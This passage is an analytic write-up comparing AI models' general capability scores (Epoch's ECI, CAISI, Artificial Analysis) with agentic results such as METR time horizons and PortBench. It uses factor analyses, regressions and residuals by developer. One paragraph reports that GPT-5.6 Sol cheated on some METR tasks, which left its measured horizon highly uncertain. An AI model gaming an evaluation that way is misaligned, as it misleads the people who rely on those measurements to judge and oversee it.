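| Fluid intelligence | ARC-AGI-2, ARC-AGI, VPCT |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | WMDP chemistry and biology, GPQA's science subsets, FrontierMath |
| Agentic capabilities | GBAEval, Remote Labor Index, SWE-Bench Pro |
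| Legacy question answering | OpenBookQA, ARC (AI2), BoolQ |

The three benchmarks that define the agentic axis all consist of long tasks. SWE-Bench Pro, for example, is a harder relative of SWE-bench Verified.

The lab tested the model by estimating how well it predicts each score from all the others. For each score, the lab took the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the actual value, then added these up. Using four axes instead of one improved this total by about 1,000, with a standard error of 33, so chance can't explain the gain. Using four instead of three improved it by 191.

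That is good evidence that the scores reflect more than one ability, but weaker evidence that one of them is a separate agentic ability. Some of the gain must come from fitting the human test-takers and the puzzles that people find easy, which a single axis can't do. The fluid-intelligence axis could account for much of the gain even if agentic ability were no different from general capability. Comparing the full model with one that lacked only the agentic axis would be more informative. The lab's three-axis version doesn't provide that comparison, because its three axes differed between repeated runs.

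The predictions are also easier than they sound, because the lab treats each reasoning setting of an AI model as a separate entry. When it predicts a model's score at high effort, it may already have that model's score at medium effort on the same benchmark. A statistical model with four abilities can more easily reproduce the peculiarities that settings of the same AI model share than one with a single ability.

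Only 6% of the possible pairings of test-taker and benchmark have a score, and the average test-taker has about six scores from which to estimate four abilities. With so little data, many different sets of axes fit about equally well. When the lab ran the calculation repeatedly without further assumptions, the runs split between two sets of axes.

The lab added two assumptions to make the runs agree. The first ranks the groups of people, so that an expert in a field, for example, must be at least as good as a skilled generalist on every axis. This assumption alone didn't stop the split. The second is that each new release in a model family, such as Claude Opus, is probably better than the previous one, and more so after a longer gap. With both assumptions, all ten runs produced the same four axes.

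The assumptions contributed much less to accuracy than the extra axes did. Without them, the four-axis model did worse by 107, while the gap between the four-axis and single-axis models was about 1,000. But the assumption about families can hide residuals. If a model has few agentic scores, the assumption pulls the estimate of its agentic ability towards what other models in its family would suggest, so a release that was unusually good or bad as an agent would look more ordinary than it was.

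Even with both assumptions, four of the ten runs placed the groups of people and 18 of the older or smaller models differently from the other six. The 18 models' positions differed only on the agentic axis. The positions of the groups of people differed between runs by an average of 2.71 units on that axis and only 0.04 on the science axis. All ten runs placed the best current models in the same positions. The agentic axis can therefore be used to compare today's leading models with one another, but not with people or the models of 2023.

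The four-axis model agrees with Burnham's analysis in separating long agentic tasks from science and mathematics. The agreement is not fully independent, because the two analyses share many benchmarks. It also doesn't confirm Burnham's Claudiness component, which is what remains after removing general capability. The agentic axis still contains general progress, so a model can be high on it simply because it is good at everything.

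The four-axis model also separates the benchmarks that have negative weights in Burnham's component. VPCT helps define fluid intelligence, and FrontierMath helps define scientific knowledge and reasoning. The lab allows only positive loadings, so a low VPCT score can't raise a model's estimated agentic ability. If this division is right, Burnham's component mixes an agentic strength with separate weaknesses that Claude models happened to have at the time. To confirm the strength, researchers would need to show that Claude models score higher on the agentic axis than their scores on the other three axes predict.

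### Why analyses find different numbers of abilities

Earlier factor analyses disagreed about how many abilities language models have. In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) examined 29 models on 27 tasks and found three factors, which they called reasoning, comprehension and language modelling (predicting the next word of a text). The three-factor model fitted the data poorly by the usual standards, as the researchers expected with so few language models. In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2023) examined 591 models on 12 tests and found one dominant factor, which accounted for about 66% of the variation, and a smaller one shared by tests of knowledge and reading. Neither study included agentic tests.

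Training can produce a factor that looks like an ability. In Burnell and colleagues' analysis, models trained to follow instructions tended to score lower on the language-modelling factor (a correlation of −0.50) and higher on the reasoning factor (0.44). The difference between the two factors therefore partly reflected which models had received this training. The Claudiness component could have a similar origin if Anthropic put more effort into computer use than OpenAI did.

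The ADeLe Team, which promotes a rival method that rates tasks on 18 capabilities defined in advance, attributes the disagreements to the choice of models and tests. Factor analysis can find an ability only if at least one test requires it and the models in the sample differ in it. If every model could use tools equally well, or none could use them, tool use would not appear as a factor, however much it mattered. A component found in models from 2024 and 2025 might therefore fade once every developer trains its models to operate a computer.

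In Krakauer's results, the share of variation explained by the general component depends on which models are included. On the same four non-agentic benchmarks, it was 92% for models released between March 2023 and March 2024, 80% for models from the next six months, and 64% for models released after reasoning models appeared. A decline is plausible, since reasoning at length helps more with mathematics than with recalling facts. But the three groups contain only eight, seven and four models, and the figure for the group of four is nearly worthless.

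A wide range of release dates strengthens the general component, just as it raises the correlations between benchmarks. With five benchmarks and 19 models, the general component accounted for 90% of the variation in scores. After Krakauer subtracted the score expected from each model's release date, it accounted for 77%. The general component therefore still explains most of the variation among models of the same age, but the share that other abilities could explain more than doubles, from 10% to 23%.

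*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) provides more direct evidence on agentic ability. It analyses the scores of 156 models on ten benchmarks. Two of these are agentic: Terminal-Bench, and τ-Bench, in which the model acts as a customer-service agent. Parallel analysis pointed to a single factor, which accounted for 75% of the variation in scores. A benchmark's loading is its correlation with this factor, and the square of the loading is the share of the benchmark's variation that the factor explains.

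| Benchmark | Loading | Variation explained | Variation left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 0.943 | 89% | 11% |
| Terminal-Bench | 0.834 | 70% | 30% |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.825 | 68% | 32% |
| τ-Bench | 0.818 | 67% | 33% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 0.768 | 59% | 41% |

After general capability is taken out, the agentic benchmarks have about as much variation left over as MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam questions, and less than Humanity's Last Exam. A model's scores can therefore depart from its general level by similar amounts on exam questions and agentic tasks.

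The residuals are still large. If the general factor leaves 30% of the variation on Terminal-Bench unexplained, a typical residual is the square root of 0.30, or about 55%, of the standard deviation of the scores. Some of that is measurement error, and the rest could include an agentic skill. Only two of the ten tests were agentic, so such a skill had little chance of appearing as a separate factor, because researchers generally need at least three tests to identify one.

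## Which models do better or worse on long software tasks than predicted?

Individual models that do better or worse than predicted are easiest to find on the software tasks of METR, a non-profit that measures how well AI agents work alone. The ECI did not include these tasks at launch, and Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* treats the ECI and METR's results as separate measures of progress, so predicting METR's results from the ECI is a reasonable test. Because the ECI includes other agentic benchmarks, the gaps between predicted and actual results will be somewhat too small.

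### How METR estimates a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives each model a time horizon, which is how long a person takes to do software tasks that the model completes half the time. The current 228 tasks cover software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and take a person anywhere from about a second to more than 20 hours.

METR first hires skilled professionals to do the tasks, times them, and uses the geometric mean of the successful times as each task's length. If one person needs two hours and another eight, the geometric mean is the square root of 2 × 8, or four hours. When nobody has completed a task, a researcher estimates its length. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) estimates that 80% of single human times are within a factor of about three of the true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates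 are within a factor of four.

METR then runs the model on each task, usually six to eight times, and marks each attempt as a pass or a fail. It fits this curve to the results:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × (ln h − ln t)))

Here t is how long the task takes a person, h is the model's time horizon, β is the slope, and ln is the natural logarithm. When t equals h, the model's chance of success is 50%. This is the same S-curve as in the ECI, but task difficulty is based on how long people take instead of on other models' scores. METR chooses the h and β that make the observed passes and failures most likely. It gives each task in a family of n related tasks a weight of 1/√n so that large families don't dominate.

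The same curve gives an 80% horizon, h × (1/4)^(1/β). It is always shorter than the 50% horizon, and much shorter if the slope is shallow.

Agents usually finish a task several times faster than people do, so a time horizon isn't the time a model spends working. It also isn't the longest task a model can complete, although Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* loosely describes it that way. GPT-5's horizon was originally about 2 hours 17 minutes, but on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

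METR gets a 95% confidence interval by randomly sampling task families, then tasks within them, then attempts, and refitting the curve each time. The intervals often extend from half the estimate to twice the estimate.

METR has changed the measure twice. In January 2026, it replaced version 1.0 of the task suite with version 1.1, which raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. Horizons from the two versions are not comparable. GPT-5's horizon, for example, was 2.3 hours in version 1.0 and about 3.6 hours in the first figures from version 1.1. On 3 March 2026, METR removed a penalty on steep slopes that it had applied by mistake, which lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

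### Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4

In mid-2025, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro (the June version) had a higher general score than Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, with 145.8 against 143.0 on Epoch AI's ECI. But Claude Opus 4 had a longer time horizon on METR's version 1.0 tasks, at 86 minutes compared with 39 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

METR's intervals for the two models' time horizons overlap, at 19 to 70 minutes and 45 to 147 minutes, but this casts less doubt on the difference than it seems to. In a reply to *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, METR staff wrote that most of the uncertainty comes from the task suite, so differences between models are generally significant. Harder tasks would probably have shortened both horizons and still left one about twice as long as the other.

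The difference in ECI is less certain. Epoch AI's 90% intervals are 144.1 to 147.6 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 140.9 to 144.5 for Claude Opus 4, so the two could be almost equally capable overall. Even then, their time horizons should have been about equal, but Claude Opus 4's was 2.2 times as long.

### A line through 27 models

A regression shows whether that pair is unusual. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* lists METR's version 1.0 horizons for a set of models, 27 of which also have ECI values in Epoch AI's data of 1 September 2026. The fit excludes GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which has no ECI value of its own. It also excludes two early versions of GPT-4 Turbo, because the ECI data has a single entry with the name of one and the release date of the other.

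Since horizons grow by multiplication, the regression uses their base-2 logarithm, which goes up by one whenever the horizon doubles. The least-squares line is:

log₂(horizon in minutes) = 5.24 + 0.205 × (ECI − 140)

An ECI of 140 therefore predicts a horizon of 38 minutes, and each additional 4.9 points doubles it. The residuals are in doublings, so +1 means the horizon was twice as long as predicted and −1 means it was half as long.

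| Model | ECI | Horizon in minutes (95% interval) | Predicted | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 130.0 | 19 (9.5–34) | 9.1 | +1.03 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 150.0 | 289 (109–1,225) | 155 | +0.90 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 134.3 | 30 (14–59) | 17 | +0.82 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 144.4 | 114 (58–209) | 71 | +0.68 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 143.0 | 86 (45–147) | 58 | +0.56 |
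| Claude Sonnet 4 | 142.3 | 75 (38–134) | 53 | +0.51 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) | 133.1 | 18 (9.0–34) | 14 | +0.38 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 146.9 | 122 (56–254) | 101 | +0.27 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 141.8 | 56 (29–93) | 49 | +0.20 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 126.5 | 6.4 (2.9–13) | 5.6 | +0.20 |
| GPT-4o (November 2024) | 129.4 | 9.2 (4.2–18) | 8.4 | +0.13 |
| Grok 4 | 146.9 | 110 (48–232) | 101 | +0.13 |
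| o1-preview | 135.8 | 22 (12–41) | 21 | +0.10 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 140.7 | 42 (19–82) | 42 | +0.01 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (April 2024) | 127.6 | 6.6 (3.2–12) | 6.5 | +0.01 |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 126.2 | 5.4 (2.5–9.7) | 5.3 | +0.01 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (March 2025) | 137.1 | 23 (12–41) | 25 | −0.11 |
| o3 | 147.1 | 91 (46–163) | 103 | −0.17 |
| GPT-5 | 150.0 | 137 (67–271) | 156 | −0.18 |
| o4-mini | 146.4 | 77 (35–151) | 94 | −0.29 |
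| DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) | 139.7 | 27 (13–51) | 36 | −0.43 |
| o1 | 142.7 | 39 (18–84) | 55 | −0.49 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 129.1 | 5.2 (2.4–10) | 8.0 | −0.63 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025) | 142.0 | 31 (13–64) | 50 | −0.68 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 146.1 | 54 (25–98) | 90 | −0.73 |
| Qwen2-72B | 125.3 | 2.2 (0.9–4.8) | 4.7 | −1.08 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (June 2025) | 145.8 | 39 (19–70) | 86 | −1.16 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro is the furthest from its prediction, with a time horizon less than half as long as its ECI score predicts. Models' horizons typically differ from the predicted ones by a factor of 1.5, or 0.58 doublings. ECI scores account for 89% of the variation in log horizon.

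Only two of the 27 predictions, those for Gemini 2.5 Pro and the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet, fall outside METR's 95% interval. One or two misses in 27 would be normal even if the ECI predicted horizons perfectly. The intervals overstate the uncertainty of the residuals, because an unlucky choice of tasks would shift all the models together, and the line with them. Even so, most of the residuals are too small to be convincing evidence on their own that a model does better or worse than predicted.

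The pattern by developer is more convincing. All nine Claude models are above the line, OpenAI's nine models average −0.1, and six of the seven models from Chinese developers are below the line. Including the Claude models in the fit moves the line towards them, which makes their advantage look smaller. They average 0.87 doublings above a line fitted only to the other 18 models, so their horizons were about 1.8 times as long as those of other developers' models with the same ECI. As with Burnham's component, though, related models from one developer are not independent evidence.

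Differences in test settings may explain part of the gap between Anthropic and OpenAI models. METR ran GPT-5, o1, o3 and o4-mini at medium reasoning effort. Epoch AI now uses each model's best result across all settings, according to Aigazine's *Epoch AI updates capability index with stronger benchmarking method*. The OpenAI models' predicted horizons may therefore be based on scores they achieved with more reasoning than METR allowed. Scaffolds and limits on how much text a model may use could also have favoured some models.

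### Epoch AI's forecast of December 2025

In December 2025, Epoch AI used the ECI in the same way to predict the horizons of three new models. Mordi, who covered the forecast for the news site Aigazine, reports an R² of 0.92, meaning the ECI accounted for 92% of the variation in the horizons used for the fit. The regression line above gives nearly the same predictions from the December 2025 ECI values.

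| Model | ECI in December 2025 | Epoch AI's forecast (hours) | Regression line (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 154.0 | 4.9 | 4.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 152.0 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 149.9 | 2.6 | 2.6 |

Only Claude Opus 4.5 has a version 1.0 horizon to compare with the forecast. METR measured 4.8 hours, nearly twice the predicted 2.6, with a wide interval of 1.8 to 20.4 hours. In a statement quoted in *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50%-time horizon of around 4 hrs 49 mins*, METR said it had too few long tasks to set a firm upper bound and did not think the high upper bound reflected the model's real ability. A commenter there notes that Claude Opus 4.5 passed about half the tasks of 4 to 16 hours but only a quarter of those of 2 to 4 hours. With so few tasks in each range, the results depend as much on which tasks are included as on how long they are.

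METR tested Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 only on version 1.1, so the size of the forecast's error for them is unclear. Within that version, however, Gemini 3 Pro came last, behind GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, although the forecast put it first. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which reproduces METR's corrected data, lists time horizons of 5.9 hours for GPT-5.2 and 4.9 hours for Claude Opus 4.5. METR's figure for Gemini 3 Pro was about 4 hours even before the March correction, which lowered recent models' horizons.

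Some of this error came from the general scores. By September 2026, Gemini 3 Pro's ECI had fallen to 153.1 and GPT-5.2's had risen to 153.3, so a forecast from the new scores would put GPT-5.2 just ahead. But Claude Opus 4.5 still had a score of 150.0, about three points below Gemini 3 Pro, despite its longer time horizon. The same thing happened in mid-2025, when an Anthropic model did better on METR's tasks than a Google model with a higher general score.

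### Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex

On 5 February 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex. Their ECI values are 155.0 and 156.2, well within each other's margins of error. METR first estimated their time horizons at about 14.5 and 6.5 hours. The March correction reduced Claude Opus 4.6's horizon to 12.0 hours. If it reduced GPT-5.3-Codex's by up to 20%, that model's corrected horizon is between 5.2 and 6.5 hours. Claude Opus 4.6's horizon was therefore about twice as long, although its ECI was slightly lower.

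Corrected version 1.1 horizons are available for five models with ECI values, and Claude Opus 4.6 stands out among them as well:

| Model | ECI | 50% horizon in hours (95% interval) | 80% horizon in minutes (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 150.0 | 4.9 (2.7–10.4) | 49 (21–105) |
| GPT-5.2 | 153.3 | 5.9 (3.3–13.6) | 66 (32–132) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 154.6 | 6.4 (3.9–11.6) | 90 (52–159) |
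| Claude Opus 4.6 | 155.0 | 12.0 (5.3–60.6) | 70 (27–170) |
| GPT-5.4 | 156.5 | 5.7 (3.1–12.8) | 54 (24–109) |

A line through these five models accounts for only 19% of the variation in log horizon, compared with 89% for the 27 models. The five have such similar general scores that nearly all the difference between their horizons remains in the residuals. Five models are too few to tell whether the slope has changed.

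Most of Claude Opus 4.6's lead depends on METR's public tasks, which make up about 15% of the total. Without them, Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon falls from 12.0 hours to 7.2, while other models' horizons generally change by only 5 to 10%. On the private tasks alone, Claude Opus 4.6 is only modestly ahead of GPT-5.3-Codex.

The public tasks that made the difference were mostly from RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems. Claude Opus 4.5 had failed every attempt at one of these problems and passed between 25% and 50% of its attempts at three others. Claude Opus 4.6 passed between 86% and 100% at all four. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the published tasks, which would have been an obvious explanation for the improvement, and simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them. Doing well on these problems involves repeatedly improving a program's performance.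 Claude Opus 4.6 seems to be good at that kind of work generally, so part of its residual may reflect a real but narrow strength.

The shape of METR's fitted curve also affects the estimated horizon. The curve allows almost no failures on very easy tasks, but models occasionally fail them. These failures make the fitted slope shallower, which lengthens the 50% horizon of a model near the upper end of the task suite. When METR changed all of Claude Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes to passes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9.

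METR also tried giving every model the same slope, which predicted results on unseen task families better than any other curve it compared. That version gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of a little over 8 hours. Adjusting for errors in the estimated task lengths brings it just below 8 hours, though METR considers that adjustment very uncertain. All these alternative estimates fall within the original interval of 5.3 to 60.6 hours.

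At 80% reliability, Claude Opus 4.6 has no lead over Gemini 3.1 Pro, since its horizon is 70 minutes and Gemini's is 90. The curve calculated from each model's two horizons has a slope of about 0.6 for Claude and about 0.96 for Gemini. On these curves, Gemini has an 85% chance of completing a one-hour task and Claude has an 81% chance. For a 24-hour task, Gemini's chance falls to 22% and Claude's to 40%. Which model did better than predicted therefore depends on the task length and reliability a user has in mind.

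### A forecast from mostly agentic benchmarks

In February 2026 an independent forecaster predicted METR's horizons from a different general score. The forecaster added four benchmarks to the ECI's data and refitted the index, keeping only ten agentic or difficult reasoning benchmarks, including SWE-Bench Pro, Terminal-Bench 2.0 and ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of abstract puzzles. The forecaster then regressed log horizon on this score for eight models from 2025, giving more weight to the stronger ones.

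With this score, Anthropic's models had slightly shorter horizons than predicted, whereas before they had longer ones. Several of OpenAI's models had longer horizons than predicted. Gemini 3 Pro again fell short, with a horizon 18.5% (about 0.3 doublings) below its prediction.

A change of sign is what one would expect if Claude models are especially good at agentic benchmarks in general. Suppose a model performs like a typical model with an ECI of 140 on exam questions and like one with an ECI of 150 on agentic benchmarks, and its horizon is typical of an ECI of 147. With a slope of 0.2 doublings per point, its residual depends on the general score as follows:

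| Content of the general score | General score | Residual (doublings) |
|---|---|---|
| Exam questions only | 140 | +1.4 |
| Half exam questions, half agentic benchmarks | 145 | +0.4 |
| Agentic benchmarks only | 150 | −0.6 |

The model does better on METR's tasks than its knowledge suggests, but worse than its other agentic results suggest. A score made up mostly of agentic benchmarks doesn't show the first result, but it is better for predicting results on another agentic test.

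The forecaster also used fewer, newer models than the 27-model regression, and at least some horizons from version 1.1, so the content of the score may not be the only reason for the change. The new tasks alone don't explain the change. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 both have an ECI of 150.0, but the Claude model had the longer horizon in both versions, at 4.8 hours to GPT-5's 2.3 in version 1.0 and 5.3 hours to 3.6 in METR's first version 1.1 figures. The gap was smaller on the newer tasks.

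A single benchmark changed the forecasts a great deal. Claude Opus 4.6's very high ARC-AGI-2 score at first gave it a much longer predicted horizon than GPT-5.3-Codex. The forecaster suspected that both developers had published their most flattering results, and guessed horizons of 8.7 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and 8.25 hours for GPT-5.3-Codex. After Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a long list of scores, refitting the index made ARC-AGI-2 look easier and SWE-Bench Pro harder, which put GPT-5.3-Codex slightly ahead of Claude Opus 4.6.

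The refitted index predicted a horizon of 11 hours for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but the model's corrected horizon is 6.4 hours, about 0.8 doublings lower. The forecaster had expected some shortfall because Gemini 3 Pro had also fallen short. Earlier Claude models had fallen slightly short too, but Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12.0 hours, well above the forecaster's guess.

### What METR can still measure

METR warns that estimates of horizons above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Only 5 of the 228 tasks take people that long, and none takes more than 30 hours, so estimates in that range depend mostly on the assumed shape of the curve. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview has a fitted horizon of 17.4 hours (interval 8.5 to 55.1 hours), which METR reports only as at least 16 hours.

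This limit affects positive residuals most. If two models have the same ECI, the one that does better than predicted reaches 16 hours first, and METR can then say that the model's residual is large but not how large.

The 80% horizon is still usable for stronger models. Claude Mythos Preview's is 3.1 hours, with an interval of 1.6 to 6.7 hours, and METR has many more tasks in that range than at longer lengths. However, the 80% horizon is sensitive to occasional failures on easy tasks, and fitting other reasonable curves raises recent models' 80% horizons by up to 100%. Comparing models by this measure would require fitting the same type of curve to all of them and running a new regression, since the slope found for 50% horizons might not apply.

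Longer tasks wouldn't remove the uncertainty that cheating causes. GPT-5.6 Sol, with an ECI of 161.1, cheated on some tasks during METR's tests in June 2026. Metavert reports that the model's horizon is about 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure, 71 hours if METR leaves those runs out, and more than 270 hours if cheating counts as success. METR considers none of these figures robust. The lowest and highest differ by more than 4.5 doublings, about four times the largest residual among the 27 models.

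As of October 2026, METR had not added any models to its public list of time horizons since May. The list had no horizon for Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3 or Claude Opus 5, whose ECI is 161.6. According to Globaia, METR used Anthropic's own version of the ECI for the benchmark trend in its November 2026 assessment of AI research at Anthropic. A general score can track overall progress this way, but calculating how far a model's agentic performance differs from what that score predicts requires a separate measurement of agentic performance.

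## Are open-weight models weaker as agents than their knowledge scores suggest?

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download. Eight of the 27 models in the regression on METR's time horizons are open-weight. Seven come from Chinese developers and the eighth is OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. Their horizons average 0.41 doublings below the line, or about a quarter shorter than predicted. Part of that shortfall arises because the nine Claude models, all closed, pull the line up. The ten other closed models average 0.19 doublings below it, so the open-weight models' horizons are only about 14% shorter than theirs at the same ECI. Leaving out Gemini 2.5 Pro, which has the largest shortfall, raises the difference to 20%.

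Kimi K2 Thinking was 0.73 doublings below the line. CAISI's separate tests gave a similar result, with the model weaker than GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 at agentic cybersecurity and software tasks. GPT-5 has a higher ECI than Kimi K2 Thinking, so its lead is expected, but Claude Opus 4's ECI is about three points lower. Some of Claude Opus 4's lead reflects the fact that Claude models are unusually good agents for their general scores.

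Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have also trailed the best closed models in general capability, by an average of 8 ECI points, according to Epoch AI. At the regression's rate of 0.205 doublings per point, that gap predicts a time horizon about a third as long. A large gap between the best open-weight and closed agents is therefore not evidence that open-weight models are worse agents than their general scores predict. Showing that requires comparing open-weight and closed models with the same general score, which CAISI's comparison of GLM-5.2 with Claude Opus 4.8 seems at first to do.

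### GLM-5.2 against Claude Opus 4.8

CAISI tested both models in July 2026, along with GPT-5.5 and the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro. These are their scores in percent, with standard errors:

| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 91.4 ± 2.0 | 90.4 ± 2.1 | 90.9 ± 2.0 | 95.5 ± 1.5 |
| OTIS AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 98.6 ± 0.8 | 97.1 ± 1.2 | 97.1 ± 1.2 | 100.0 |
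| FrontierScience (olympiad science) | 74.5 ± 3.1 | 73.5 ± 3.1 | 79.5 ± 2.9 | 79.0 ± 2.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 75.3 ± 2.0 | 73.6 ± 2.8 | 87.1 ± 1.5 | 81.0 ± 1.8 |
| PortBench | 41.7 ± 4.5 | 43.8 ± 5.4 | 60.7 ± 4.0 | 78.0 ± 2.6 |

PortBench is an unpublished agentic benchmark from CAISI. The model gets a working command-line program and has to rewrite it in another programming language. The score is the share of hidden test cases that the new program passes. GLM-5.2 scored 19 points below Claude Opus 4.8, about three times the standard error of the difference.

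The open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro match Claude Opus 4.8 or come within a point of it on GPQA Diamond and OTIS AIME. A general score based on those two tests would predict about the same agentic results for all three models. The two open-weight models would then score far below the prediction, and one could conclude that they know as much as Claude Opus 4.8 but lack some agentic skill.

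The mathematics scores are too close to the maximum to support that conclusion. OTIS AIME has 30 problems worth 3.3 points each, and all the models in the table are within 2.9 points of each other, which is less than the value of one problem. CAISI also used a prompt supplied by Z.ai for its mathematics tests and found that scores were 5 to 10% lower without it, so the wording of the prompt affected scores more than the choice of model did.

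Saturation can produce a false residual even if a single ability determines all of a model's scores. Two models with abilities of 3 and 4, whose expected scores follow the S-curve, would score 95% and 98% on a knowledge test with a difficulty of 0, a gap that sampling error could easily hide. On an agentic test with a difficulty of 3, they would score 50% and 73%. Someone who treated their knowledge scores as equal would conclude that the first model is a weaker agent than its knowledge score predicts, when it is actually less capable overall.

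Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2 tie on GPQA Diamond, but Claude Opus 4.8 leads by 5 points on FrontierScience, which leaves more room for differences. The standard error of that difference is 4.2 points, so the lead is weak evidence that Claude Opus 4.8 is better at science. Still, it suggests that the tie on GPQA Diamond should not count for much.

### A prediction from CAISI's overall score

CAISI's broader general score also uses item response theory. It treats each question or task separately and assumes that they differ only in difficulty. A gain of 400 points multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten. On this measure, GLM-5.2 is about level with GPT-5.2, a model from December 2025, rather than with Claude Opus 4.8.

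GPT-5.2's PortBench result would therefore be the natural comparison, but CAISI's assessments of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro don't include it. The assessment of DeepSeek V4 Pro, which CAISI (2026) published in May, does give overall scores and agentic results for four other models or versions, enough for a rough line for each benchmark:

| Model | Overall score | PortBench (%) | Residual | SWE-bench Verified (%) | Residual |
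|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 749 | 41 | +0.1 | 73 | −0.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 800 | 44 | −0.6 | 74 | −0.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 999 | 60 | +0.8 | 79 | +1.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1260 | 78 | −0.3 | 81 | −0.7 |

DeepSeek V4 Pro's PortBench score is almost exactly what its overall score predicts. GPT-5.4 mini, a closed model with a similar overall score, did about equally well. DeepSeek V4 Pro appears weaker as an agent than its general score predicts only when that score leaves out tests on which the models still differ.

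The fit looks closer than the data justify. A line fitted to only four data points tends to pass close to them, and PortBench scores have standard errors of several points. The residuals are also too small because the overall score includes PortBench itself. CAISI weights five domains equally, and two of them, software and cybersecurity, consist mostly of agentic tests.

GLM-5.2 may do worse on PortBench than its overall capability predicts. CAISI judged DeepSeek V4 Pro to be about as capable as GPT-5, and GLM-5.2 about as capable as the later GPT-5.2, so GLM-5.2's overall score should be above 800. If that score were 900, the line would predict 52% on PortBench, 10 points more than GLM-5.2 got, which would leave about half of its 19-point gap to Claude Opus 4.8 unexplained. If the overall score were 820, the shortfall would be about 4 points, less than the standard error of GLM-5.2's PortBench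 score.

Here too, the size of the shortfall depends on which general score is used. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, a chart based on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, puts GLM-5.2 level with GPT-5.4 instead of GPT-5.2. Expectations based on that index would be higher, so GLM-5.2's shortfall would be larger.

The gap between GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Verified mostly reflects a strength of Claude Opus 4.8 rather than a weakness in GLM-5.2. GLM-5.2 got 75.3%, close to the 76% that the line predicts for its overall score of 900. Claude Opus 4.8 got 87.1%, while the line predicts only 82% even for a model as capable as GPT-5.5. This strength is consistent with the Claude models' long time horizons.

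GLM-5.2 also does relatively well in cybersecurity, an agentic field that CAISI rates separately, using tasks such as building attacks on Chrome's JavaScript engine. CAISI places it level in this field with Claude Opus 4.6, which has a higher overall score than DeepSeek V4 Pro and came out two months after GPT-5.2. A general lack of agentic skill should have lowered GLM-5.2's cybersecurity results too.

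Open-weight models compare less well on longer attacks. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute had models carry out a many-step attack on a simulated company network. TechInformed reports that the leading US models completed 28.5 steps on average, while the open-weight Kimi K3 completed 17 and GLM-5.2 completed 11. Later steps need longer sequences of actions, so completing 39% as many steps as the leading models doesn't mean GLM-5.2 did 39% as much work. The leading US models are also more capable overall, so we can't tell from these averages whether GLM-5.2 did worse than its general benchmark scores predict.

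### Artificial Analysis's two indices

Figures from Artificial Analysis in September 2026 suggest the opposite. At the time, it published a general Intelligence Index and an Agentic Index, which it described as a measure of "tool use, planning, autonomy, and complex problem solving". A vendor's post lists both indices as of 3 September for 13 releases, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and two open-weight models, MiniMax-M3 and Z.ai's GLM-5.3-Flash.

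The least-squares line through the 13 releases is roughly:

predicted Agentic Index = 1.2 × Intelligence Index − 16.4

| Model | Intelligence Index | Agentic Index | Agentic minus intelligence | Predicted Agentic Index | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (closed) | 61.2 | 51.5 | −9.7 | 57.1 | −5.6 |
| MiniMax-M3 (open-weight) | 45.4 | 36.1 | −9.3 | 38.1 | −2.0 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash (open-weight) | 57.5 | 58.2 | +0.7 | 52.6 | +5.6 |

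MiniMax-M3's agent score is close to what the line predicts from its general score, while GPT-6 Astra's is well below. MiniMax-M3 scores 9.3 points lower as an agent than on general benchmarks, and GPT-6 Astra's gap is about the same. But the line predicts a gap of 7.3 points at MiniMax-M3's general score and only 4.2 at GPT-6 Astra's.

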